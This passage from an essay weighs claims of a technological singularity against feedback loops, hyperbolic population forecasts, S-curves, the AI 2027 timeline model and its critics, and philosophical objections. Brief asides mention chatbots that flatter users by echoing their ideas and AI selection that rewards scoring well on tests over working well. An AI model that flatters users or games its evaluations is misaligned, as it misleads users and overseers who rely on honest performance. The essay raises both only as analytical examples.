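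This certainty is conditional, like the one Good claimed for an intelligence explosion, and engineers prevent howls by keeping the condition from being met. They can turn down the amplifier or move the microphone. In a hearing aid, where the microphone has to stay close to the loudspeaker, they can use an adaptive filter. *In-the-Loop Training of Deep Feedback Cancellation for Hearing Aids* describes how such a filter estimates the returning sound and subtracts it, which lowers the effective loop gain without turning down the sounds the wearer wants to hear.

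Feedback can be very powerful even below the threshold. A loop gain of 0.99 raises the total gain from 10 to 1,000, but every disturbance eventually fades. It is hard to tell at first which side of the threshold a system is on. With a forward gain of 10, the first ten passes through the amplifier add up to 96 times the input if the loop gain is 0.99, and 105 times if it is 1.01. After 500 passes, the totals are 993 and about 144,000, if nothing saturates first.

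The same difficulty arises in Mikhail Burtsev's model of AI research, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He compares how much a gain in AI capability adds to later research with how much harder it makes further progress. If the ratio, *R*, is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones, but they may grow so slowly at first that the change looks like ordinary acceleration. Progress can also be rapid with *R* below 1 if people put enough money and effort into research, just as a sound system can be loud because somebody is shouting into it.

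The resemblance to the howl is also mathematical. A howl grows at the rate ln(*AB*)/*T*, where *T* is the time for one trip around the loop. When research is fast enough, the growth rate in Burtsev's model approaches ln(*R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the strength of such a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, much as engineers multiply *A* by *B*. The resemblance doesn't show whether *R* is above 1 in any laboratory, which has to be measured.

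Measuring only one part of a system can also give false reassurance. Suppose two sound systems in the same hall each have a loop gain of 0.8, so neither would howl alone. If each also picks up enough of the other's sound to add 0.3, in step with its own, the pair has a loop gain of 1.1 and both will howl. Burtsev derives a similar result for organisations that learn from one another, where each could be below the threshold while the field as a whole was above it.

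### Where the infinity comes from

The gain formula gives an infinite value at a particular setting of the volume control, not at a particular time. With a steady input, the output rises linearly if the loop gain is exactly 1, and it rises exponentially if the loop gain is fixed above 1. Neither kind of growth reaches infinity in a finite time, so anyone who expects technology to become infinitely advanced by some year needs a different mechanism from the one that makes an amplifier howl.

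The formula gives an infinite answer because it assumes that the amplifier has the same gain at every loudness, which stops being true near the amplifier's limit. But the change before that point can still be enormous. In the worked case, the howl reaches ten million times the original disturbance before it stops growing. In thermal runaway, another example of positive feedback, a hot component passes more current, which heats it further and may destroy it. The fact that nothing can grow forever is therefore a poor reason to expect an intelligence explosion to be mild.

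The physicist Tom Murphy applies saturation to society in *The Magic of Feedback* (Resilience, 2026). He begins with an operational amplifier, which magnifies the difference between two voltages, perhaps a million times. A difference of one millivolt would become 1,000 volts, but the output stops at the supply voltage, which engineers call a "rail", and stays there. Murphy then describes farming and fossil fuels as positive feedback and writes that people now "screech and squeal and careen toward the rails", meaning the limits of the planet.

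Murphy's subject is ecology, and he doesn't discuss a technological singularity. He expects the runaway to burn itself out, because positive feedback doesn't last long anywhere in nature. The amplifier illustrates well why growth must stop, but it can't show how soon. Murphy gives no figure for the planet comparable to an amplifier's supply voltage, which a technician can read on a label. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could accept everything he writes about amplifiers and still think the limits of machine intelligence are very far away.

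### Why the howl carries no message

A person speaking into a microphone in a deep voice can set off a high-pitched howl. *Positive feedback* attributes the pitch to the equipment, the acoustics of the room, and the position of the microphone relative to the loudspeaker. If sound takes 10 milliseconds to go around the loop from microphone to loudspeaker and back, and the equipment doesn't shift the wave, it returns in step at 100 hertz, 200 hertz, and other multiples of 100, because a whole number of waves fits into each trip.

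The signal then grows fastest at whichever of these frequencies has the highest gain. *Deep AHS* (2023), which proposes a way to suppress howling, describes the result as circular amplification at certain frequencies. Suppose the loop gain is 1.1 at one frequency and 1.05 at another. After 169 trips around the loop, the first has grown about 2,600 times as much as the second. This is why a howl sounds like a single note and contains none of the original speech.

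The loop amplifies a signal until its meaning is gone, which is the closest the comparison comes to the claim that people could make no sense of a singularity. The only useful question left is Land's, about how the signal spreads. But the howl is easy to describe, and an engineer who knows the room and the equipment can estimate its pitch and loudness beforehand, though she could not have predicted the speaker's next sentence. Losing its message can make a process more predictable, so the howl doesn't support Vinge's claim that our models would fail.

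The comparison suggests which of Vinge's initial conditions might matter. Speaking better words into the microphone would make no difference to the howl, but moving the microphone might change its pitch or prevent it. By analogy, people who want to influence an intelligence explosion should pay more attention to how the feedback loop works than to what they feed into it.

Even this lesson doesn't hold for all positive feedback. Kuphaldt's amplifier goes to the positive or the negative end of its range, depending on the direction of the first nudge, and stays there. Its final state therefore records the direction of a nudge that may have been too small to measure. Engineers use the same effect to store information. *Positive feedback* describes the flip-flop, a circuit that can store one bit of computer memory because strong positive feedback keeps it in one of two states until a new signal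 changes it.

The writer Audrey Watters, in *The Machinery of Feedback*, applies "howlround", an audio engineer's word for the howl of feedback, to chatbots that agree too readily with their users. She thinks people who talk to such a chatbot hear their own ideas back, magnified and distorted. In her version some of the message survives and becomes louder, whereas a howl in a room drowns the message out. Which of these happens depends on what the loop amplifies most.

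### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky's own comparison was with a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission can cause others. The average number of further fissions each one causes corresponds to the loop gain, and the time between one fission and the next corresponds to the time sound takes to cross the room. With an average of 1.1, the number of fissions in each round would follow the same curve as the microvolts in the amplifier.

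The two comparisons feel different mainly because of where the growth stops. In a bomb, each round of fissions takes roughly ten nanoseconds and can nearly double the number of fissions. Eighty doublings multiply one fission by about 10^24 in less than a millionth of a second. The growth stops because the uranium blows apart, which is also a form of saturation. People will probably associate a chain reaction with disaster and a howl with a technician turning down the volume, but the mathematics that the two processes share gives no reason to prefer either picture.

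Operators of a nuclear reactor can also control a chain reaction for years at a time, using rods that absorb neutrons so that each fission causes about one more on average. A small share of the neutrons, under one percent, emerge seconds or more after the fission that produced them. As long as the reaction can't sustain itself without these late neutrons, they slow its growth enough for people and machinery to respond. Whether anyone can stop a runaway may therefore depend on how long each cycle takes as well as how strong the feedback is.

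Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor shares a weakness with the comparison to an amplifier's howl. In a reactor, the number of neutrons grows, but the multiplication factor depends mainly on the fuel and how people have arranged it. Similarly, a louder sound doesn't improve the amplifier. In Good's argument, the machine produced in one cycle designs the next, so an increase in intelligence may also change how fast intelligence grows.

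### Where technology differs from a sound system

If a loop can change its own gain, a gain above 1 no longer guarantees a runaway. Suppose the gain is 1.1 on the first cycle, then 1.09, then 1.081, with the excess over 1 shrinking by a tenth each time. The gain always stays above 1, but the quantity never exceeds about 2.65 times its original size. This could happen if every machine designed a slightly better one, but each improvement was harder to find than the last. If the gain rose instead, growth would be faster than exponential.

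Cycle times can change too. The first sound system needed 169 trips because its loop gain was only 1.1. With the same gain, if the first trip took 10 milliseconds and each later trip took a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many trips would fit into 100 milliseconds, and the formula would reach infinity at the end of that time. Sound can't cross a room in ever-shorter times, but better machines might shorten the time needed to design their successors. Ord proves that when feedback proceeds in steps, growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the steps shorten towards zero fast enough.

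The limits on technology are also less definite than an amplifier's supply voltage. An amplifier can't build itself a larger power supply, but a research programme might discover a method that makes further progress possible. In Burtsev's model, research usually gets harder as capability approaches the limit of a given approach, so *R* falls below 1 and self-amplification ends. A breakthrough can raise the limit and restart self-amplification. Growth would then come in several bursts with slower periods between them, whereas an amplifier's howl rises once and stays at the level set by the supply voltage.

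The comparison is least convincing when it treats the products of technology as noise. An amplifier returns whatever reaches the microphone, but engineers test a new design and discard it if it fails. The results that feed into the next round have therefore passed some check, and a working chip or a correct proof stays useful however quickly the next one arrives. The loop could still distort its builders' aims. If their tests slightly favoured machines that scored well over machines that worked well, many rounds of selection could magnify that preference, as a sound system magnifies a small difference in gain between two notes.

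## The view that it can be predicted and dated

People who think a singularity can be dated base their predictions on how steadily technology as a whole has advanced. Nobody knows which company will make the best chip in ten years, but the price of computing has fallen along a fairly smooth curve for decades.

To date the singularity, a forecaster needs a quantity to measure, a rule for extending it into the future, and a level that counts as the singularity. If the growth is exponential, a mistake about the level changes the date fairly little. For a quantity that doubles every year, setting the level a thousand times too low makes the date only about ten years too early. A mistake about the rule can make the date wrong by centuries, or lead the forecaster to date an event that never happens.

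### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his rule the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces the tools for the next, as when engineers used the computers of the 1980s to design the faster chips of the 1990s. He expects exponential growth because of this feedback.

Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil thinks another then takes over. In computers, for example, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. So the overall curve can keep rising smoothly even though each technology levels off.

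He draws two dates from such curves. He expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with judges questioning a person and a machine by text and trying to tell which is which. He expects the singularity itself in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), published nineteen years after the book that made the idea popular. It is unusual for a technology forecast to stay unchanged for so long, but neither date has arrived, so his consistency is not yet evidence that he is right.

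Kurzweil bases his forecast on a long record that mostly tracks hardware, but his threshold for 2045 is a billionfold increase over human intelligence. He therefore has to assume that more computing brings a proportionate gain in intelligence. Under Vinge's half-joking law that each doubling of hardware improves software by the same fixed amount, a billionfold increase in hardware, or about thirty doublings, would bring only thirty equal steps of improvement.

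### The doomsday formula of 1960

Population forecasting offers a better test, because one famous formula reaches infinity in 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the curve to two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960) and gave the date as Friday, 13 November.

Von Foerster and his two co-workers, who worked in an electrical engineering department, began with a simple model of a population that grows at a constant percentage rate. Biologists usually assume that this rate falls as a population becomes crowded, which works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and his co-workers thought that people were different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is like one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may play better. On this view, a larger population produces better technology, which raises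 the growth rate.

In their equation, the growth rate per person is *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), where *N* is the population and *a*₀ and *k* are constants. Multiplying by *N* gives the growth of the whole population:

d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the equation for hyperbolic growth. The solution is *N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*, where *K* is another constant and *t*₀ is the date on which the formula reaches infinity.

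They found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, far too wide to pick out a day. The decimal .87 does fall in mid-November, but the 13th was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, by the physicist Yakovenko (2025), points out that it was von Foerster's birthday.

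Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backwards and calculated that the first human, a lone "Adam", lived 200 billion years ago. This was many times the age of the universe, so they knew the formula failed for the distant past.

The table compares the formula's results with the world population, in billions. The figures for 1960 to 2011 come from FindEasy, which lists the year the population reached each round number. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) gives the November 2022 date when the United Nations announced the eight billionth person. The last figure is a UN projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

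| Date | Formula | Actual or projected population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2011 | about 12 | 7 |
| 2020 | 27 | under 8 |
| November 2022 | 45 | 8 |
| July 2026 | over 470 | 8.3 |

For three decades the real population was above the curve, so someone who checked the totals in 1987 might have thought doomsday would come earlier than predicted.

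The growth rate would have been a better warning than the population total. In the formula, the rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which gives 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate was about 1.2 percent at the start of the 2000s and is about 0.8 percent now, according to DataReportal. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev 2018) dates the start of the divergence to the early 1970s, when the totals still seemed to fit the formula. A total depends on all past growth, so it can stay close to a curve for decades after the growth process has changed.

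### Why the population didn't run away

The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. For most of history, better farming meant that more children survived, so technology increased the population, and a larger population improved technology. During the twentieth century, technology's effect on population growth weakened. Women now have 2.3 children on average, compared with 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

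The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks people have fewer children mainly because rising living standards gave them things they would rather do. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter against Kurzweil, Modis (2012) notes that only China imposed birth control nationwide by law, and that it has just a fifth of the world's people.

Unlike an amplifier's howl, population growth stopped accelerating well before it met a physical limit such as a lack of food or room, because one part of the feedback loop had changed. A forecaster who looked only for physical limits would have missed this. The change came from people's choices about their own families, which the formula had no term for.

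Von Foerster and his co-workers knew that people might escape the doomsday they predicted. Below their paper's title, they wrote that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They used this absurd result to argue for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. They suggested laws and heavy taxes, and expected such control to be extraordinarily difficult. Families have since shrunk to nearly that size, mostly without such a mechanism.

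The margin of 5.5 years was therefore misleading, even if the arithmetic behind it was sound. It measured how closely the estimates fixed the date, assuming that growth was hyperbolic and would stay that way. It left out the main risk, which was that the growth would change.

Even among hyperbolic fits, the date is less certain than the margin suggests. *End of the world in 2026?*, on the Lithuanian science site Mokslas plius, lets readers adjust the formula themselves. A doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonably good fit.

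### Yakovenko's new fit

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that falls to zero on the singular date. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they rise above it.

He found that the population followed a different curve before 1700. It grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE and then somewhat faster than that, on a curve that would reach infinity in the year 3130. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, Charlemagne could not have predicted a doomsday near 2026 even with perfect figures. Someone who fitted the curve in 1690 would have been wrong by eleven centuries, because the data predated the steam engine.

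Yakovenko also replaced the infinity with a new forecast, a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The population he studied has never fallen on this scale, so the predicted fall comes from the type of curve he chose. The UN's figure of 8.3 billion for July 2026 is already above his peak, but this is not a fair test because he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's.

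The growth rate is a fairer test. His formula implies that the population should be growing by about 0.34 percent a year in mid-2026, while the UN projection in Statistics Times is 0.83 percent. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak in 2092. Both agencies estimate births and deaths country by country. They could also be wrong, but a good fit to three centuries of totals is a weak reason to prefer a date more than fifty years earlier.

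### Lists of great events

Progress in general is harder to count than population, but some forecasters have tried to measure it by listing the great events of history and looking at the gaps between them. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chart of this kind, "Countdown to Singularity", that runs from the distant past to modern technology. One version uses a list that Modis had compiled.

Korotayev analysed 27 events from that list, beginning with the origin of the Milky Way and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He divided one by the number of years to the next event, which gives a rate of events per year, and fitted this equation:

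rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*)

The equation gives about one great event per thousand years around the time of Christ and one per century around 1829. It accounts for over 99.8 percent of the variation. The acceleration follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029, although Kurzweil had described it as exponential. Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil hadn't noticed this, since Kurzweil had printed a graph of a hyperbola a few pages after the chart.

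The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled another list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's. Korotayev checked the references for both lists and found that they shared no sources, and that the lists differed greatly for most of the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. But Panov's list produced almost the same equation, with a singular date of 2027. Korotayev took this similarity, together with the doomsday formula's date, as evidence of a real pattern in the history of life.

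Modis himself had doubts about his list. He had drawn it from fifteen timelines, but one had come without dates and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wondered whether the acceleration might be an illusion created by people remembering more of the recent past. Someone had told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet, and he asked whether anybody would remember either in a thousand years.

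Fading memory can produce the equation Korotayev found. A historian might remember one great event from 8,000 years ago, one from 4,000, one from 2,000, one from 1,000 and so on. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the age. The 2 is close to Korotayev's constant, 2.054. The singular date would be the year the historian made the list, so a historian in 1500 whose memory faded in the same way would have got 1500. The writer Kevin Kelly has made a similar objection to Kurzweil's charts.

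This also weakens the argument from independent lists. Modis and Panov used different books, but both looked back from around the year 2000. The exact singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few events, since moving it by twenty-five years makes no visible difference to the fit for events as old as the dinosaurs. Panov's own calculation from his list gave a date of 2004, twenty-three years earlier than Korotayev's.

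Such a list is also hard to refute. Continuing Korotayev's equation from the internet in 1995 puts the next great events in about 2012 and 2020. A supporter could choose the success of neural networks at recognising images in 2012 and the large language models of about 2020. A critic could reply that neither belongs on a list with the first flowering plants. The equation doesn't resolve this disagreement, because people choose which events to include.

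Population figures don't depend on anyone's memory in this way, so the doomsday formula is Korotayev's best supporting evidence. But population stopped following that curve half a century ago. Korotayev accepts this, and he expects an inflection point around 2029, after which change will slow down, rather than an enormous acceleration in technology. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. People who agree about the curve up to the present can therefore still make opposite predictions.

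### Modis and the S-curve

Modis argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. He uses the logistic equation, in which the rate of growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what remains before a ceiling. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly at first because few people know it, and slows again at the end because few are left to tell. Such growth follows an S-shaped curve that is almost exponential at the start.

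Exponential curves and S-curves are hard to tell apart early on. Modis calculated that the exponential is only 15 percent above the S-curve when the quantity has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. By the time the difference is clear, the quantity can still grow about sevenfold. In his example of American oil, an exponential curve fitted total production well from 1859 to 1951, but the fit steadily worsened after that.

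Modis then fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his own list of events. The exponential put the next great event in 2009, the one after in 2015, and further ones in 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change by about 2023. The gaps shrink towards zero because the fit is exponential in the number of events, not in years. The S-curve put the next event in 2033 and the one after in 2078. In 2012 he wrote that nothing since 2009 was an obvious candidate for a great event. Infinite change didn't arrive in 2023 either, which rules out that extrapolation but not a slower acceleration.

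Kurzweil accepts that exponentials eventually turn into S-curves. According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that new S-curves replace old ones, and that the final levelling-off will come so long after the singularity that it doesn't matter. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which must also level off.

This answer is probably right, but it doesn't help with dates unless someone can find the ceiling of the larger curve. Modis's own work shows how difficult that is. An S-curve he fitted to world population since 1900 levelled off this century, but one he fitted to population since the time of Christ had a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, in the year 2700. He gave that figure an uncertainty of 75 percent, but even a quarter of it would be more than fifty times today's population.

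Some of his ceilings were also much too low. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold from its level in about 2012, when the largest processors had a few billion. Apple's M2 Ultra, made in 2023 by joining two chips, has 134 billion. He thought internet use outside America and the European Union would rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years and then pause. Well over half the world's people now use the internet. He had allowed for later waves of growth, which makes his S-curves as hard to refute as Kurzweil's series of technologies.

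Kurzweil expects growth to continue and Modis expects it to stop, but both treat people's choices as largely unimportant. Modis thinks society regulates itself unconsciously, so that if Ralph Nader hadn't campaigned for safer cars, someone else would have.

### Doubling times that shrink

The best-known recent attempt to date the arrival of very capable AI also uses a curve that reaches infinity. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes machines becoming superintelligent in 2027. The project considered that year plausible, though it wasn't the middle estimate in any of its forecasts. It supported the scenario with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost.

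One of their methods uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a task takes a skilled person and how often an AI system completes it. If a system succeeds at one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, its 80 percent time horizon is one hour. This horizon had been growing exponentially. The authors gave roughly 40 percent probability to that continuing, and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

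If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, the third 3.24 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Here is how a 15-minute horizon would grow, compared with one that doubles every 4 months.

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if each is 10% shorter | Months if each takes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 16.4 | 20 |
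| 10 | 256 hours | 26.1 | 40 |
| 20 | about 131 working years | 35.1 | 80 |
| 40 | about 137 million working years | 39.4 | 160 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | 40 | Never |

The central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, which means the curve reaches infinity at 45 months. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal drew attention to this in 2025. Titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* shows that the date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which doublings shrink. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a target of a trillion years, the curve would reach the target before the end of 2029.

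The authors' model stopped extending the curve at a threshold, before the curve became infinite, much as an engineer stops using the gain formula near the amplifier's limit. The approach to infinity still affects the forecast dates. Nikola Jurkovic put the threshold for a superhuman coder at a month and a half of human work, and his co-author Eli Lifland put it at ten years. These thresholds are about two years apart if every doubling takes 4 months, but about seven months apart with the shrinking doubling times in the table. A large disagreement about what AI would need to do therefore hardly changes the forecast.

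The authors expected doublings to get easier because they thought that a person who can do a week-long project needs few extra skills to do a year-long one. They suggested that going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each of those steps is roughly six doublings, and six successive reductions of 10 percent leave about half. titotal doubts that a year-long project takes so few extra skills. An amateur can often finish a week's programming job by following tutorials, but a year's job takes experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

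The paper applies this shrinkage before separately adding the effect of AI that speeds up AI research. That effect is the more usual reason for expecting acceleration in growth models with research inputs, but it is not the reason for the 10 percent.

METR had only eleven data points, which were not enough to settle the matter. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable constants, both matched about equally well. By 2030, the task length was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

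Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. Lifland agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. They still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that publishing a flawed model was useful because other people could improve on it. Other readers were divided. *The practical value of flawed models* described an earlier run of the code with the probability of the superexponential curve set to about zero, because the curve seemed so suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

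Lifland was already revising the model. In the version he put online in June 2025, he replaced the 10 percent with a range of values and allowed the shrinking to begin later. The middle estimate from his preferred method moved to 2030. But titotal calculated that the new version had a roughly 90 percent chance of eventually becoming superexponential, and found a delayed start even harder to justify.

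The predicted fall in doubling time can be tested. On the original curve, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month, so a doubling time of 4.5 months in early 2025 should have been about 3.3 months a year later. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead estimated the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. That is closer to steady exponential growth than to the original curve, though the estimate averages over many months of uneven progress and could hide a recent change.

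## The view that the idea is not well defined

Some critics doubt that the word "singularity" refers to any definite event, though forecasters who disagree about its date assume that they are all talking about the same one. A 2023 paper in a philosophy journal presents this doubt as a trilemma, an argument that gives opponents three options and tries to show that each is bad. The argument is aimed at people who believe that a singularity is likely soon and that we should act now to make it benefit us, or at least do us no harm.

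1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense or a metaphorical sense, or it is nonsense.
2. If the sense is literal, a singularity is an artefact of mathematics that turns up in theory but probably never in nature.
3. If the sense is metaphorical, the data do not settle whether a singularity is coming, because they fit a rival hypothesis equally well.
4. If the concept is nonsense, every claim that uses it is meaningless.
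5. So a singularity is a mathematical artefact, or the evidence leaves it undecided, or people who predict one are saying nothing.

The recommendation that follows is to drop the concept and work on real problems.

Step 3 is about evidence, and data can leave a question undecided only if the question means something, so anyone who relies on that step is no longer arguing that the idea is ill-defined. The rival hypothesis, that technology follows one of Modis's S-curves, is compatible with a singularity in the metaphorical sense. Such a singularity is only a radical transformation of human life, and an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would bring one. As with the amplifier, a law that growth must level off doesn't show that it will level off early.

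The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that technological progress has accelerated. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compared his own life with his grandmother's, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. He thought that he had seen less progress than she had, despite the regular doubling of computing power. His comparison shows that "technology is accelerating" can be true of transistors but not of child mortality, so people who say it need to specify what they are measuring. It doesn't prove that progress slowed, since he chose the inventions himself.

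The case for calling the concept nonsense is weaker. The trilemma leaves nonsense as the remaining option when the other readings have unwelcome consequences, but unwelcome consequences don't make a word meaningless. The argument also relies on Karl Popper's test, which says that evidence must be able to refute a scientific claim. Popper meant this as a test of science, not of meaning. Nobody could refute the claim that someone sang on a particular hill ten thousand years ago, but everyone understands it.

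### What happens near the speed of sound

Many formulas contain infinities that never occur, so the literal reading of "singularity" needs closer examination. For example, a simple formula for water circling a drain calculates its speed by dividing a constant by the distance from the centre, which gives an infinite speed at the exact centre. In a real basin, friction slows the innermost water, and the centre is often a column of air.

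The philosopher David Chalmers described a singularity of this kind in 2010. If a new generation of machines takes two years to design, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would stop this, but he thought that machines might far surpass people before then. According to the trilemma, he must either defend the impossible infinity or admit that he is using a metaphor.

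The history of aviation shows why he can reasonably refuse to choose. In the 1920s Ludwig Prandtl and Hermann Glauert separately worked out how to correct the pressures on a wing, as measured at low speed, for flight at higher speeds:

pressure coefficient = low-speed value / √(1 − *M*²)

Here *M* is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The correction is 1.15 at Mach 0.5, 1.4 at Mach 0.7, 2.3 at Mach 0.9 and 7.1 at Mach 0.99. At Mach 1 the formula divides by zero, and the pressure it gives becomes infinite.

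No aircraft has ever experienced infinite pressure. The formula assumes that small changes have small effects and that the air flows past the whole wing at about the same Mach number. It works well up to about Mach 0.7, but both assumptions fail closer to the speed of sound.

But something important does happen there. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* describes how Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales built a fast wind tunnel in 1918 to study propellers, whose tips move much faster than the aircraft. Above a critical speed, 350 miles an hour in one test, lift dropped and drag rose steeply. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, John Stack found the cause in 1934, when he photographed shock waves forming above a wing. *The Compressibility Burble and the Effect of Compressibility on Pressures and Forces*, which reports wind-tunnel tests,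 also attributes the extra drag to a shock wave.

A shock wave is thinner than a sheet of paper, and air pressure and temperature jump almost discontinuously across it. Anderson thinks the physics of flow differs strikingly below and above the speed of sound. When Chuck Yeager made the first supersonic flight in October 1947, a shock formed over the wings at about Mach 0.87.

So a formula can fail near a real change. Chalmers can likewise use his four-year sum as a sign that some real change is coming, without believing in the infinity or treating it as a figure of speech. But the comparison gives him only limited support, because the formula was wrong about what the change would be, though roughly right about where it would come. It predicted that lift would rise without limit, whereas the lift on real wings fell.

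Engineers also had a reason, independent of the formula, to expect trouble at the speed of sound. Pressure disturbances travel through air at that speed, so they can't get ahead of a faster aircraft and move the air out of its way. A forecaster who gets a date by fitting a curve to history has no comparable reason to single out that date. Population growth did change after a hyperbola was fitted that pointed to 2026, but the change was a slowdown that began half a century before that date.

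Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, nevertheless defended such dates. They wrote that singularities are idealisations that do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They put the critical date for both population and economic output at 2052, give or take ten years, though a simple curve fitted to population alone, with the date allowed to vary, gave 2078. Population growth had already peaked in about 1970. They considered this consistent with the 2052 date because the gap of about eighty years is only 4 percent of the two thousand years they had studied. But a date that allows the transition to begin eighty years early is of little use to anyone who wants to know what will happen in their lifetime.

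### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, that a singularity is an illusion produced by the way people draw graphs. He reposted the essay twenty years later because people still thought they were living through a singularity.

An exponential curve on an ordinary graph looks like a wall at its right-hand end. If a quantity doubles every five years, half of its final height comes from the last five years, whatever year the graph ends. Extending the graph by ten years shrinks the old wall to a quarter of the new height, and a new wall appears at the new end. Kelly therefore thought that people at any time in history could have drawn the curve and seen the wall at their own date. He concluded that the singularity is "meaningless" because every point on the curve is equally a singularity.

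In his May 2006 *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and that his singularity was not a discrete event. He repeated that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, so arguments about infinity were irrelevant.

He also pointed out that a curve that looks the same everywhere can have different effects at different points. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which was also three doublings but changed far more people's lives.

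Kurzweil is right about this, and his example answers much of Kelly's argument. The curve itself has no special point, but the number of people in the world gives a level to measure it against. Similarly, Kurzweil used 10^16 calculations per second as a conservative estimate of the computing needed to simulate the human brain. A curve of computing power crosses that level on a definite date, however the graph is drawn, but this doesn't settle whether anything would change on that date.

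His comparison with a horizon helps his case less, because in general relativity a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing unusual on crossing the horizon. This resembles another of Kelly's arguments, that people cannot see a transition of this kind from within it. In Kelly's example, a single neuron could not imagine a mind, and the growth of the brain would look to it like a slow, smooth gathering of neurons. Kelly also tells a story in which a caveman announces to the others around a fire that they are all talking, and they respond by asking whether he has finished with his bone.

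Kelly still calls the coming "phase shift" real, and expects people to recognise it slowly, once they have the tools to see it. He applies the word "meaningless" to the wall on the graph, which he thinks is in the wrong place wherever anyone draws it.

The claim that nobody can see a transition from within seems too strong. Friedrich Engels wrote about an "industrial revolution" in 1845, while it was happening. Instruments can also detect what people cannot feel. Yeager's flight through the speed of sound was smooth, but the meter in his cockpit paused at Mach 1.02 and then jumped to 1.06. People who decide in advance what to measure may be able to recognise a transition without waiting for historians. Kelly also doesn't explain how he can know that a change is coming if nobody can recognise it while it is happening.

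### Why a hyperbola is different

Kelly's main example was Kurzweil's chart of great events, "Countdown to Singularity". Both of its axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis shows years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line to the right, and the extended line seemed to show a singularity happening now.
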